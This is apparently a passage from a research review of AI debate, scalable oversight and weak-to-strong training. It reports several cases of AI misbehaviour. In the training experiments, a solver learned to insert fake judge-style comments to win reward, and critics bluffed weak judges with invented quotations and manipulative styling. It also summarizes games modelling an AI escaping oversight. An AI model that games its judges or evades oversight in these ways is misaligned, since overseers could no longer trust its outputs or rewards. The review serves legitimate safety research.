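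The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The final gap of ten points is statistically significant (p < 0.01). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one such experiment in 100.

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). They treat the sceptics' figure as compatible with chance in the text (p = 0.2) but mark it as significant in a caption. Debate helped both groups equally, by about seven points. The difference came from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Much of the drop came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. When mainstream judges started with the right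 answer and the consultant argued against it, they ended with the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

In this experiment, debate therefore helped mainly by stopping people from abandoning right answers. It was less effective at correcting confident mistakes. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, a third switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 42% after consultancy. That difference could be due to chance.

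Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies, though still not closely. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50%" to every question would score 0.25.

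The experiment is a weaker test of false beliefs than its design suggests. Before any debate, the sceptics were only two points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so people's general views of the pandemic had little effect on their answers to these claims. The debaters' sources also gave them some information that the judges lacked. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

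In the main study in *Confirmation bias*, which didn't involve debate, 106 British freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on the same four subjects and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. People scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". An opposing debater is meant to supply such information, but the study didn't test whether it would have changed people's minds.

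### Debates on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, chose subjects on which most people have weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. They collected judgements from 507 people across five experiments. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. The participant then chose between two specific statements, one consistent with each general statement. For supersonic aircraft, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and that it funded exploratory research and gave up. In the main debate experiment, participants then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again.

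Among the 92 people in this group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). In a separate group of 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debates carried information. After reading them, 19 people (35% of those who began wrong) switched to the right answer, and four (11% of those who began right) switched to the wrong one. If people had just guessed again, the two rates should have been about equal.

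But 57.6% is still low for a choice between two answers. It is 53 right out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The improvement is statistically significant, but it started from below chance, and its size may be an overestimate. Two other groups read debates in the same way, and before they discussed them, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, so ten points is probably a better estimate of the gain than sixteen.

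Debate's advantage over consultancy is uncertain for similar reasons. The two groups finished nine points apart, and chance would produce a gap that large between groups of this size about one time in four. The gap in improvement is wider, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more wrong answers to correct.

Prior beliefs mattered much more here than in the COVID-19 experiment. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% among people who began with the false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who began with the true one. Neither change is statistically significant on its own after correction. The misinformed group gained more, but after the debate they still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

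Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the general statement on its side, so that the two could not drift towards the same position in different words. This rule probably made lying harder than it would be in practice. In the supersonic example, the AI with the false answer had to insist that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic airliner while its opponent cited Concorde. A debater free to choose its lies could pick one that was harder to refute. The answer key is also weak, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from published sources and no specialists checked them. For example, they counted as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends a good deal on what counts as an organ.

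If debate taught people something about a subject, they should also do better on related questions. In a test of this, another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. They scored 50.56% on the first question before the debate and 58.43% on the second one after it. Compared with random guessing, this gives p = 1.0 after correction, so it isn't evidence of any benefit. Carro and colleagues nonetheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.43% is close to the 57.6% that people scored on the question actually debated. But the difference between those two scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is too wide a range to show that they are the same.

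### Juries and weighted votes

A jury can be more accurate than its members if they make independent mistakes. When three judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 60%, that is about 65%. But if *p* is 45%, the majority is less accurate than a single judge, at about 43%.

Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and working out what each group would have decided. Under simple majority voting, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Under weighted voting, in which more confident judges count for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 in both cases). The 65.3% was the best result for human judges in the study, and it is close to what the formula predicts for independent judges who are each right about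 60% of the time. The evidence for weighting by confidence is weak, however, because weighted voting got only two more groups right than majority voting did (47 of 72, compared with 45).

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each participant joined a discussion with two AIs that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. A practical advantage of voting is that judges can work separately, and nobody can talk them out of a correct answer.

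### Winning by style

The AIs in these experiments argued in their ordinary style, but an AI trained to win debates might learn whatever style people fall for. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues measured how much style alone can change a verdict. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Each of 369 participants read one six-turn debate, without seeing the story, and decided which side had named the culprit. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus.

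In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues had an AI rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They tested four methods:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to facts from the opening so that they frame everything that follows;
- verbosity, which makes the same case at greater length;
- jargon, which adds legal or forensic vocabulary;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options.

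They sometimes manipulated the style of the side that accused the culprit and sometimes that of the side that accused the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of style from the effect of truth.

The manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, though the data are reasonably compatible with effects from 2.9 to 14.2 points (the 95% confidence interval). Liu and colleagues calculated the 8.6-point figure by estimating how often people chose the first speaker when that speaker used the manipulation and when the opponent did, then halving the difference. The estimates for single methods ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Only about 75 people judged each method, and none of these estimates was statistically significant alone. The data give no reason to think that the methods differ in strength. The verbosity figure also needs some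 caution, because the longer arguments included an extra supporting reason, which a judge could reasonably give weight to.

In the raw percentages, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time when neither side used a manipulation, 67% when the first speaker used one and 50% when the second speaker did. Only the second speaker, then, appeared to gain from manipulation. The average gain of 8.6 points therefore shouldn't be read as a fixed bonus for any debater, though the 71% is imprecise because only 72 people judged the debates without manipulation.

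Liu and colleagues also filtered the manipulated debates. They showed each one to six AI judges, kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and untested padding or jargon would probably do less. This selection is less of a flaw for AI safety than it would be elsewhere, because training a debater against a judge also selects whatever sways that judge. A debater trained directly on human verdicts might find stronger methods, but Liu and colleagues told their AIs which tricks to use and did not test whether a model would discover them in training.

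Warning the judges might not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues asked afterwards, 55% of the people who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing biased behaviour, but so did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side were less likely to have sided with it (48%, compared with 63% of the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit, presumably because the manipulated side was telling the truth half the time. Familiarity with the particular trick made no difference.

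Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a bigger effect than any of the manipulations had. The study can't show that speaking order caused this gap, because the order never changed within a story. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could come entirely from differences in how hard the stories were to solve.

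### Whether the two 2026 experiments conflict

The table compares the gains from debate. The pooled figure for Carro and colleagues and the accuracy for Liu and colleagues combine numbers that they report separately.

| Experiment | What the debate gave the judge | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and verified quotations from a hidden story | 60%, unaided | 88% |
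| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources, and replies to questions | 63.2%, before the debate | 70.1% |
| *Confirmation bias*, small test | One argument for each answer | 69%, chat with the AI only | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues, three groups pooled | Three rounds of argument | 48%, before the debate | 59% |
| Liu and colleagues, unmanipulated debates | Six turns about a hidden story | 50%, guessing | 51% |

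The last row is surprising because Liu and colleagues also hid the story from the judge. With 72 judges and four stories, the estimate is rough, but it is far below 88%. The most likely reason is that a detective story seldom contains a sentence that settles who did it. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's pointed heels have left dents in a thick carpet, while an innocent colonel has a baggy suit with pockets big enough to hide a necklace. Both facts came up in the debates, and judges had to decide which mattered more. Of the judges who explained their choice by physical evidence such as the dents, 85% were right, compared with 25% of those who gave other reasons. If hidden-story debates help judges mainly by giving them quotations, we should expect them to help less when debaters can quote the evidence but can't make its meaning obvious.

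The central findings of the two October papers are compatible. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate in which neither AI was told to exploit their biases, while Liu and colleagues compared different versions of the same debate. A debate can inform its readers on average and still leave them open to a trick. The sizes of the two effects should worry anyone who hopes to use debate. If a shift of 8.6 points carried over to judges who are right 59% of the time, and only the liar used the trick, their accuracy would fall to about 50% and the benefit of debate would disappear.

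A trained opponent would have the same incentive to use such tricks, and an honest debater can be long-winded too. The effects might then cancel out, or they might favour the liar, who has less evidence to offer and more to gain from style. Liu and colleagues never manipulated both sides at once, and Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to persuade. Neither experiment therefore tests the original claim that truth keeps an advantage when both sides argue as well as they can.

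The two papers' results differ on confident judges, which affects how to run a jury. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of the most confident 28%. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, and more confident participants were somewhat more likely to have sided with the manipulated debater. Weighting votes by confidence would help in the first case but could give manipulated judges extra influence in the second.

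Simple majority voting can also make verdicts less accurate. In the hardest detective story, only 29% of the judges who explained their reasoning named the culprit. A majority of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be right about 20% of the time. A jury helps only on questions where the average judge does better than chance, and for hard-to-check claims there is no answer key to test whether the average judge does.

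## Debates judged by weaker AI models, and training on their verdicts

Training AI systems by debate takes far more verdicts than people could supply. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models to test judges on nine sets of questions, without training anything. Researchers therefore often replace the human judge with a language model weaker than the debaters and score its verdicts against an answer key.

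### What the weaker model stands in for

Using a weak model in place of a human judge assumes that the gap between weak and strong models roughly resembles the gap between people and an AI that outperforms them. The two gaps may differ in kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, so a person might fail in quite different ways. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF but takes its ratings from a model.) A model may also judge badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues suspected that training had prepared their judges to answer questions directly, as most benchmarks require, but not to weigh two opposing cases.

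A developer may use its previous model to grade the next one during training. In that case, experiments with AI judges test the actual arrangement, rather than using the weaker model as a stand-in for a human judge.

In the 2024 study, debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but it hardly improved on the judge's unaided answers when there was no information gap. The results from letting the AI choose its side are more useful for training. In open consultancy, the AI convinced the judge as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so training on those verdicts would risk reinforcing the AI's mistakes. When the AI faced an opponent, the judge sided with it slightly less often if its answer was right and much less often if its answer was wrong.

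### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for conditions under which debate helps without an information gap. A strong model, the proposer, tries to solve a programming problem or a puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, which requires working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. A critic then chooses whether to agree or disagree with the answer and gives reasons. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and marks the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic.

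They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts them all is 70% accurate without having told any answer apart from another. The F1 score for one type of verdict combines precision (the share of those verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of the cases deserving that verdict that received it):

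F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that calls every answer correct is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A second judge that accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.76. A gain of 14 points in macro-F1 may therefore mean a much smaller gain in accuracy.

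The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone, the change in macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Task | Debater, alone | Judge, alone | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
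| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt raised the baseline and reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt.

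Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the more harmful error in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while failing to reward a right one only wastes an example.

Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer, and that the judge must test the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. In both pairings, the judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and tended to simply report its disagreement.

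The judge's ability to solve the problems didn't predict the outcome. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited, presumably because checking a proposed rule against a few grids is easier than finding the rule. Both requirements held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show which matters more. The explanation in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, is that the judge has to be above a threshold of capability. That fits the code results too, since only the strongest of the three judges there gained. Five pairings are too few to decide between the explanations.

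Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique. In the pairings that benefited, removing the later rounds of rebuttal left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Consultancy still did worse than debate on the code problems after a second consultant was added to match the extra computing that a critic uses.

The judges that benefited from reading the critic's output scored within three points of the critic's macro-F1. A developer could have obtained nearly the same labels without the judge by recording whether the critic agreed. A judge becomes necessary when the critic has an incentive to mislead, which these critics lacked because nobody trained them to win.

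### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues showed their debates about unfamiliar science to AI judges as well as to people. The table shows how often each judge chose the true statement before and after reading the debates.

| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
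| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 is about as large as the improvement for GPT-5.2 but could more easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but doesn't reliably help weaker models. The comparison is uneven because the people started at about 48% accuracy and rose to 59%, while most of the models started at about 85% or more. Those models already had most answers right, so debate could correct only a few mistakes and could change many right answers to wrong ones.

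Gemma's result is more worrying because it shows that, for a judge like Gemma, debate with an opponent who must always disagree can be worse than no debate. One debater always defended the false statement, so a judge that can't assess arguments and follows whatever it has read will end up near 50% accuracy, whatever it knew beforehand. The weak judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues didn't get worse in this way, perhaps because the critics in those experiments could agree with a correct answer.

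Carro and colleagues also tried to give AI judges false beliefs by writing them into the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the false general belief, chose the true specific statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given similar instructions, rose from 3.5% to 20%. Among people who really held the false belief, the figure rose from 20% to 44%. The AI results partly measure how firmly a model sticks to its instructions, so they are weak evidence about how AI judges would handle beliefs of their own.

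Juries of AI judges brought no clear benefit either. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, and making three copies of the same model reach a consensus lowered it from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped only in juries of seven different models, where accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. In juries of identical models, outvoted judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong.

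### What a judge's verdicts would reward

For training, a judge's accuracy matters less than the difference between what a model earns for telling the truth and what it earns for lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring that difference directly. They have an AI argue for the true answer and record the probability the judge then gives it, repeat this for the false answer, and subtract the logarithms:

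score difference = log *p*(true answer, when argued for) − log *p*(false answer, when argued for)

If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. If it believes both with probability 0.9, the difference is zero, and training would give the model no reason to prefer the truth. A protocol therefore earns no credit on this measure if its judge is trusting and is usually right only because current models are usually truthful.

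In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the only judge, debate produced the largest difference. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, but a test with one judge and one type of problem can't show how general this is.

Their measure assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood does so about as well as a model that wanted to deceive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether a model argues differently when it defends a position it has rejected. They asked four models moral and political questions repeatedly, in different words, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its position when the wording changed. The models then debated these questions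 before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

All four models won more often when defending the position they had given earlier. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which model had written them, it rated the arguments that models made against their own stated beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

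It seems at least as likely that the judge simply shared the debaters' opinions, since models learn from similar text. In the main format, it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which model defended that side. If the judge's opinions usually matched the debaters', the debaters would win more often when defending their own beliefs, even if they argued no better for them. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate led the judge to the truth.

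The models also tended to abandon their stated position when told that the judge held the opposite one, though nobody had trained them on this judge's verdicts. Such training would make them do this more often wherever agreeing with the judge earned more reward than being right.

### Training a solver against a critic

The first attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first gain, using reading comprehension questions on which each debater had to defend an assigned answer. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues instead tested whether a critic can stop the answering model from learning to fool its judge.

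They used competition mathematics problems and kept the answer key out of training, so that it served only to measure what was happening. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model that stayed fixed throughout. The model in training, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below the judge's own accuracy and soon passed it. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model, acting as solver, reads a problem, reasons in private and writes out a solution with a final answer.
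2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides eight separate times whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward *r* is the share of those verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
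5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded solutions and critiques more likely, and the next round begins.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with single-player training, which leaves out the critic and rewards the solver for convincing the judge. In single-player training, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. The solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's own words. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

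With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty. The judge's verdicts kept tracking the true answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Accuracy on problems held back from training peaked at 74.74% with debate and 72.63% without it. The same model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.30%, which serves as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is therefore:

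PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% figure uses the best result of single-player training as its baseline. Measured instead from the judge's own accuracy on these problems, 66.7%, debate recovers 76% of the gap and single-player training recovers 56%. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap that remained after single-player training, a gain of two percentage points in absolute terms.

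The two-point gain probably understates debate's practical benefit. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find each peak, and a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop. Training too long would reduce accuracy under single-player training but have little or no effect under debate. But debate training used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, and the comparison doesn't separate that from the critic's effect.

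### Keeping the critic from fooling the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, critiques kept getting longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long objections. A critic that always wins ruins the training, because the solver then gets almost no reward whether its answer is right or wrong.

Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, found similar results and pooled them for the figures above. At 150 words, the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language. It still occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy held steady. They think fooling the judge is the likely default in debate training without such restrictions.

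A critic may need more than the 150-word limit to explain a subtle error. Naming one bad step may be enough in a competition problem, but the limit would be a severe restriction in a dispute over how to weigh several medical trials. It also doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the critic can't find however many words it is allowed.

Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only for the solver's losses, and late in training it seldom conceded that a solution was correct. It behaved the same as a critic told to make the strongest case against the solver.

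Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of its problems, so they restricted its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. That may be part of the explanation, but the critic also took over in Kenton and colleagues' own runs without a word limit, so limiting the critic's words may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

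Rebuttals also helped more in training than Elasky and colleagues had found at test time. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to bluff this judge by inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, and accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved without a rebuttal. The critics in the test-time experiment seldom invented faults, so rebuttals had much less to correct.

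Whether the critic needs training is less settled. Kenton and colleagues got no benefit in preliminary runs with a fixed critic. They report that Gould and colleagues (2026) found that critiques helped but that optimising the critic added little. Gould and colleagues selected among several outputs instead of retraining their models, and this may put too little pressure on the solver to find a fixed critic's weak points.

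In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic, first to classify solutions as right or wrong and then to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but made only slow progress in convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely.

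### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

All these judges were only moderately weaker than the models they judged. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as the gap grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

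They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. In debate, the judge plays the overseer. The other games were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, a game of hiding and finding malicious code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating performance in each game to general ability, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

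| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's estimated success rate is barely better than guessing. It is far higher than the rates for the other games, but a judge guessing at random picks the right side of a debate half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

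These figures already account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of four stages works 90% of the time, all four work about 66% of the time.

The trend within debate was more encouraging than the headline estimate. On questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, ability mostly made little difference. In the malicious-code game, by contrast, the attacking side gained more from greater ability. But Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive without training them to. Kenton and colleagues found their most effective deceptions only after long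 training against a particular judge, so greater ability might help debaters more if they were trained to deceive.

### What a safety case would also need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for AI systems trained by debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, Buhl's team argued that debate training can produce honest systems if it supplies a trustworthy reward signal and if further assumptions hold about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. An accurate judge addresses only the condition about the reward signal.

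Training has converged when neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorems about debate apply only at that point. To test for convergence, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. After about 40% of training, later versions no longer consistently beat earlier ones, so training seemed to have converged. But accuracy had also levelled off, below what the answer key could achieve, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

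Exploration matters because training can reinforce only what a model tries. If the critic never explains a real error in a way the judge can follow, training can't reward it for doing so. This may be why the critic has been slow to get better at convincing the judge of the truth, though an unreliable judge would produce the same pattern.

The safety case is meant to establish honesty, but these experiments measured whether final answers in mathematics were correct. In the closest test of honesty, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. The solver soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and have not yet tried it on a model that learned to mislead during earlier training.

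## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate works only if the judge can follow the argument. Weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, doesn't require this. If a man with high blood pressure asked for advice from an AI trained on thousands of fallible judgements about medicines, he would have to trust that the AI had not learned to repeat the mistakes.

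### The OpenAI experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues ran the first large test in December 2023. They used small language models in place of human supervisors, and their students went up to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. These models are now long out of date, but later researchers have kept the procedure:

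1. Take a set of questions with known answers and split it in half.
2. Train a small model on the correct answers to the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
3. Have the supervisor label the second half. In the language tasks each label is a probability, such as 70% that a statement is true.
4. Train the strong model, or student, on those labels without showing it the correct answers.
5. Train another copy of the strong model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.
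6. Test all three models on new questions and work out the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers.

Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, which could have made the results look better than they were. To limit this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

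| Task | PGR with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (is this answer right?) | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A modified training target, up to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
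| Reward modelling (which of two chatbot replies did a person prefer?) | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra fine-tuning on the replies without preference labels, by 10 to 20 points |

In the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. In chess they recovered less, so Burns and colleagues tried smaller steps. The weakest model trained a slightly stronger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next. This helped in chess, but it made little difference in the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

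The chess results also show a weakness of PGR. Some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than they had been before training on any, when they knew chess only from game records in their original training data. Their PGR could still be positive, because it measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy rather than over the student's own earlier accuracy.

Reward modelling is the most important of the three tasks for current AI systems, because RLHF uses a reward model's scores to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues took the poor result as evidence that ordinary RLHF will probably work badly once models outperform the people rating them. They did not settle why the student did so much worse on this task than on the language tasks. One possibility is that a preference between two replies mixes accuracy with tone, length and personal taste, so the student has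 no single concept for the weak labels to bring out.

### A training target that lets the student disagree

Training adjusts a model to bring its predictions closer to a target. In plain weak-to-strong training, the target is the supervisor's label, so the student gets a penalty for disagreeing even when it is right. Burns and colleagues tried to correct this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answer into the target:

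target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Under plain training the target is 0.3, which pulls the student's estimate down towards the supervisor's. The other method rounds the student's estimate to 1 and gives it a weight of α in the target. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student's estimate hardly changes. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn from the supervisor's labels what the task is.

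With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. A GPT-2-level supervisor could bring GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

The method risks reinforcing the student's confident mistakes along with its correct answers. It also relies on outside knowledge of what proportion of answers should be true. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers counted as "true", which suits a benchmark built to contain equal numbers of true and false answers. For other data, a developer would have to estimate the proportion from the supervisor's labels.

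Later results with other models were less impressive. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (November 2025), Lang, Huang and Li used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives the PGR on school science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense questions about a short text (CosmosQA).

| Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
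|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7% | 46% | 61% | 65% |
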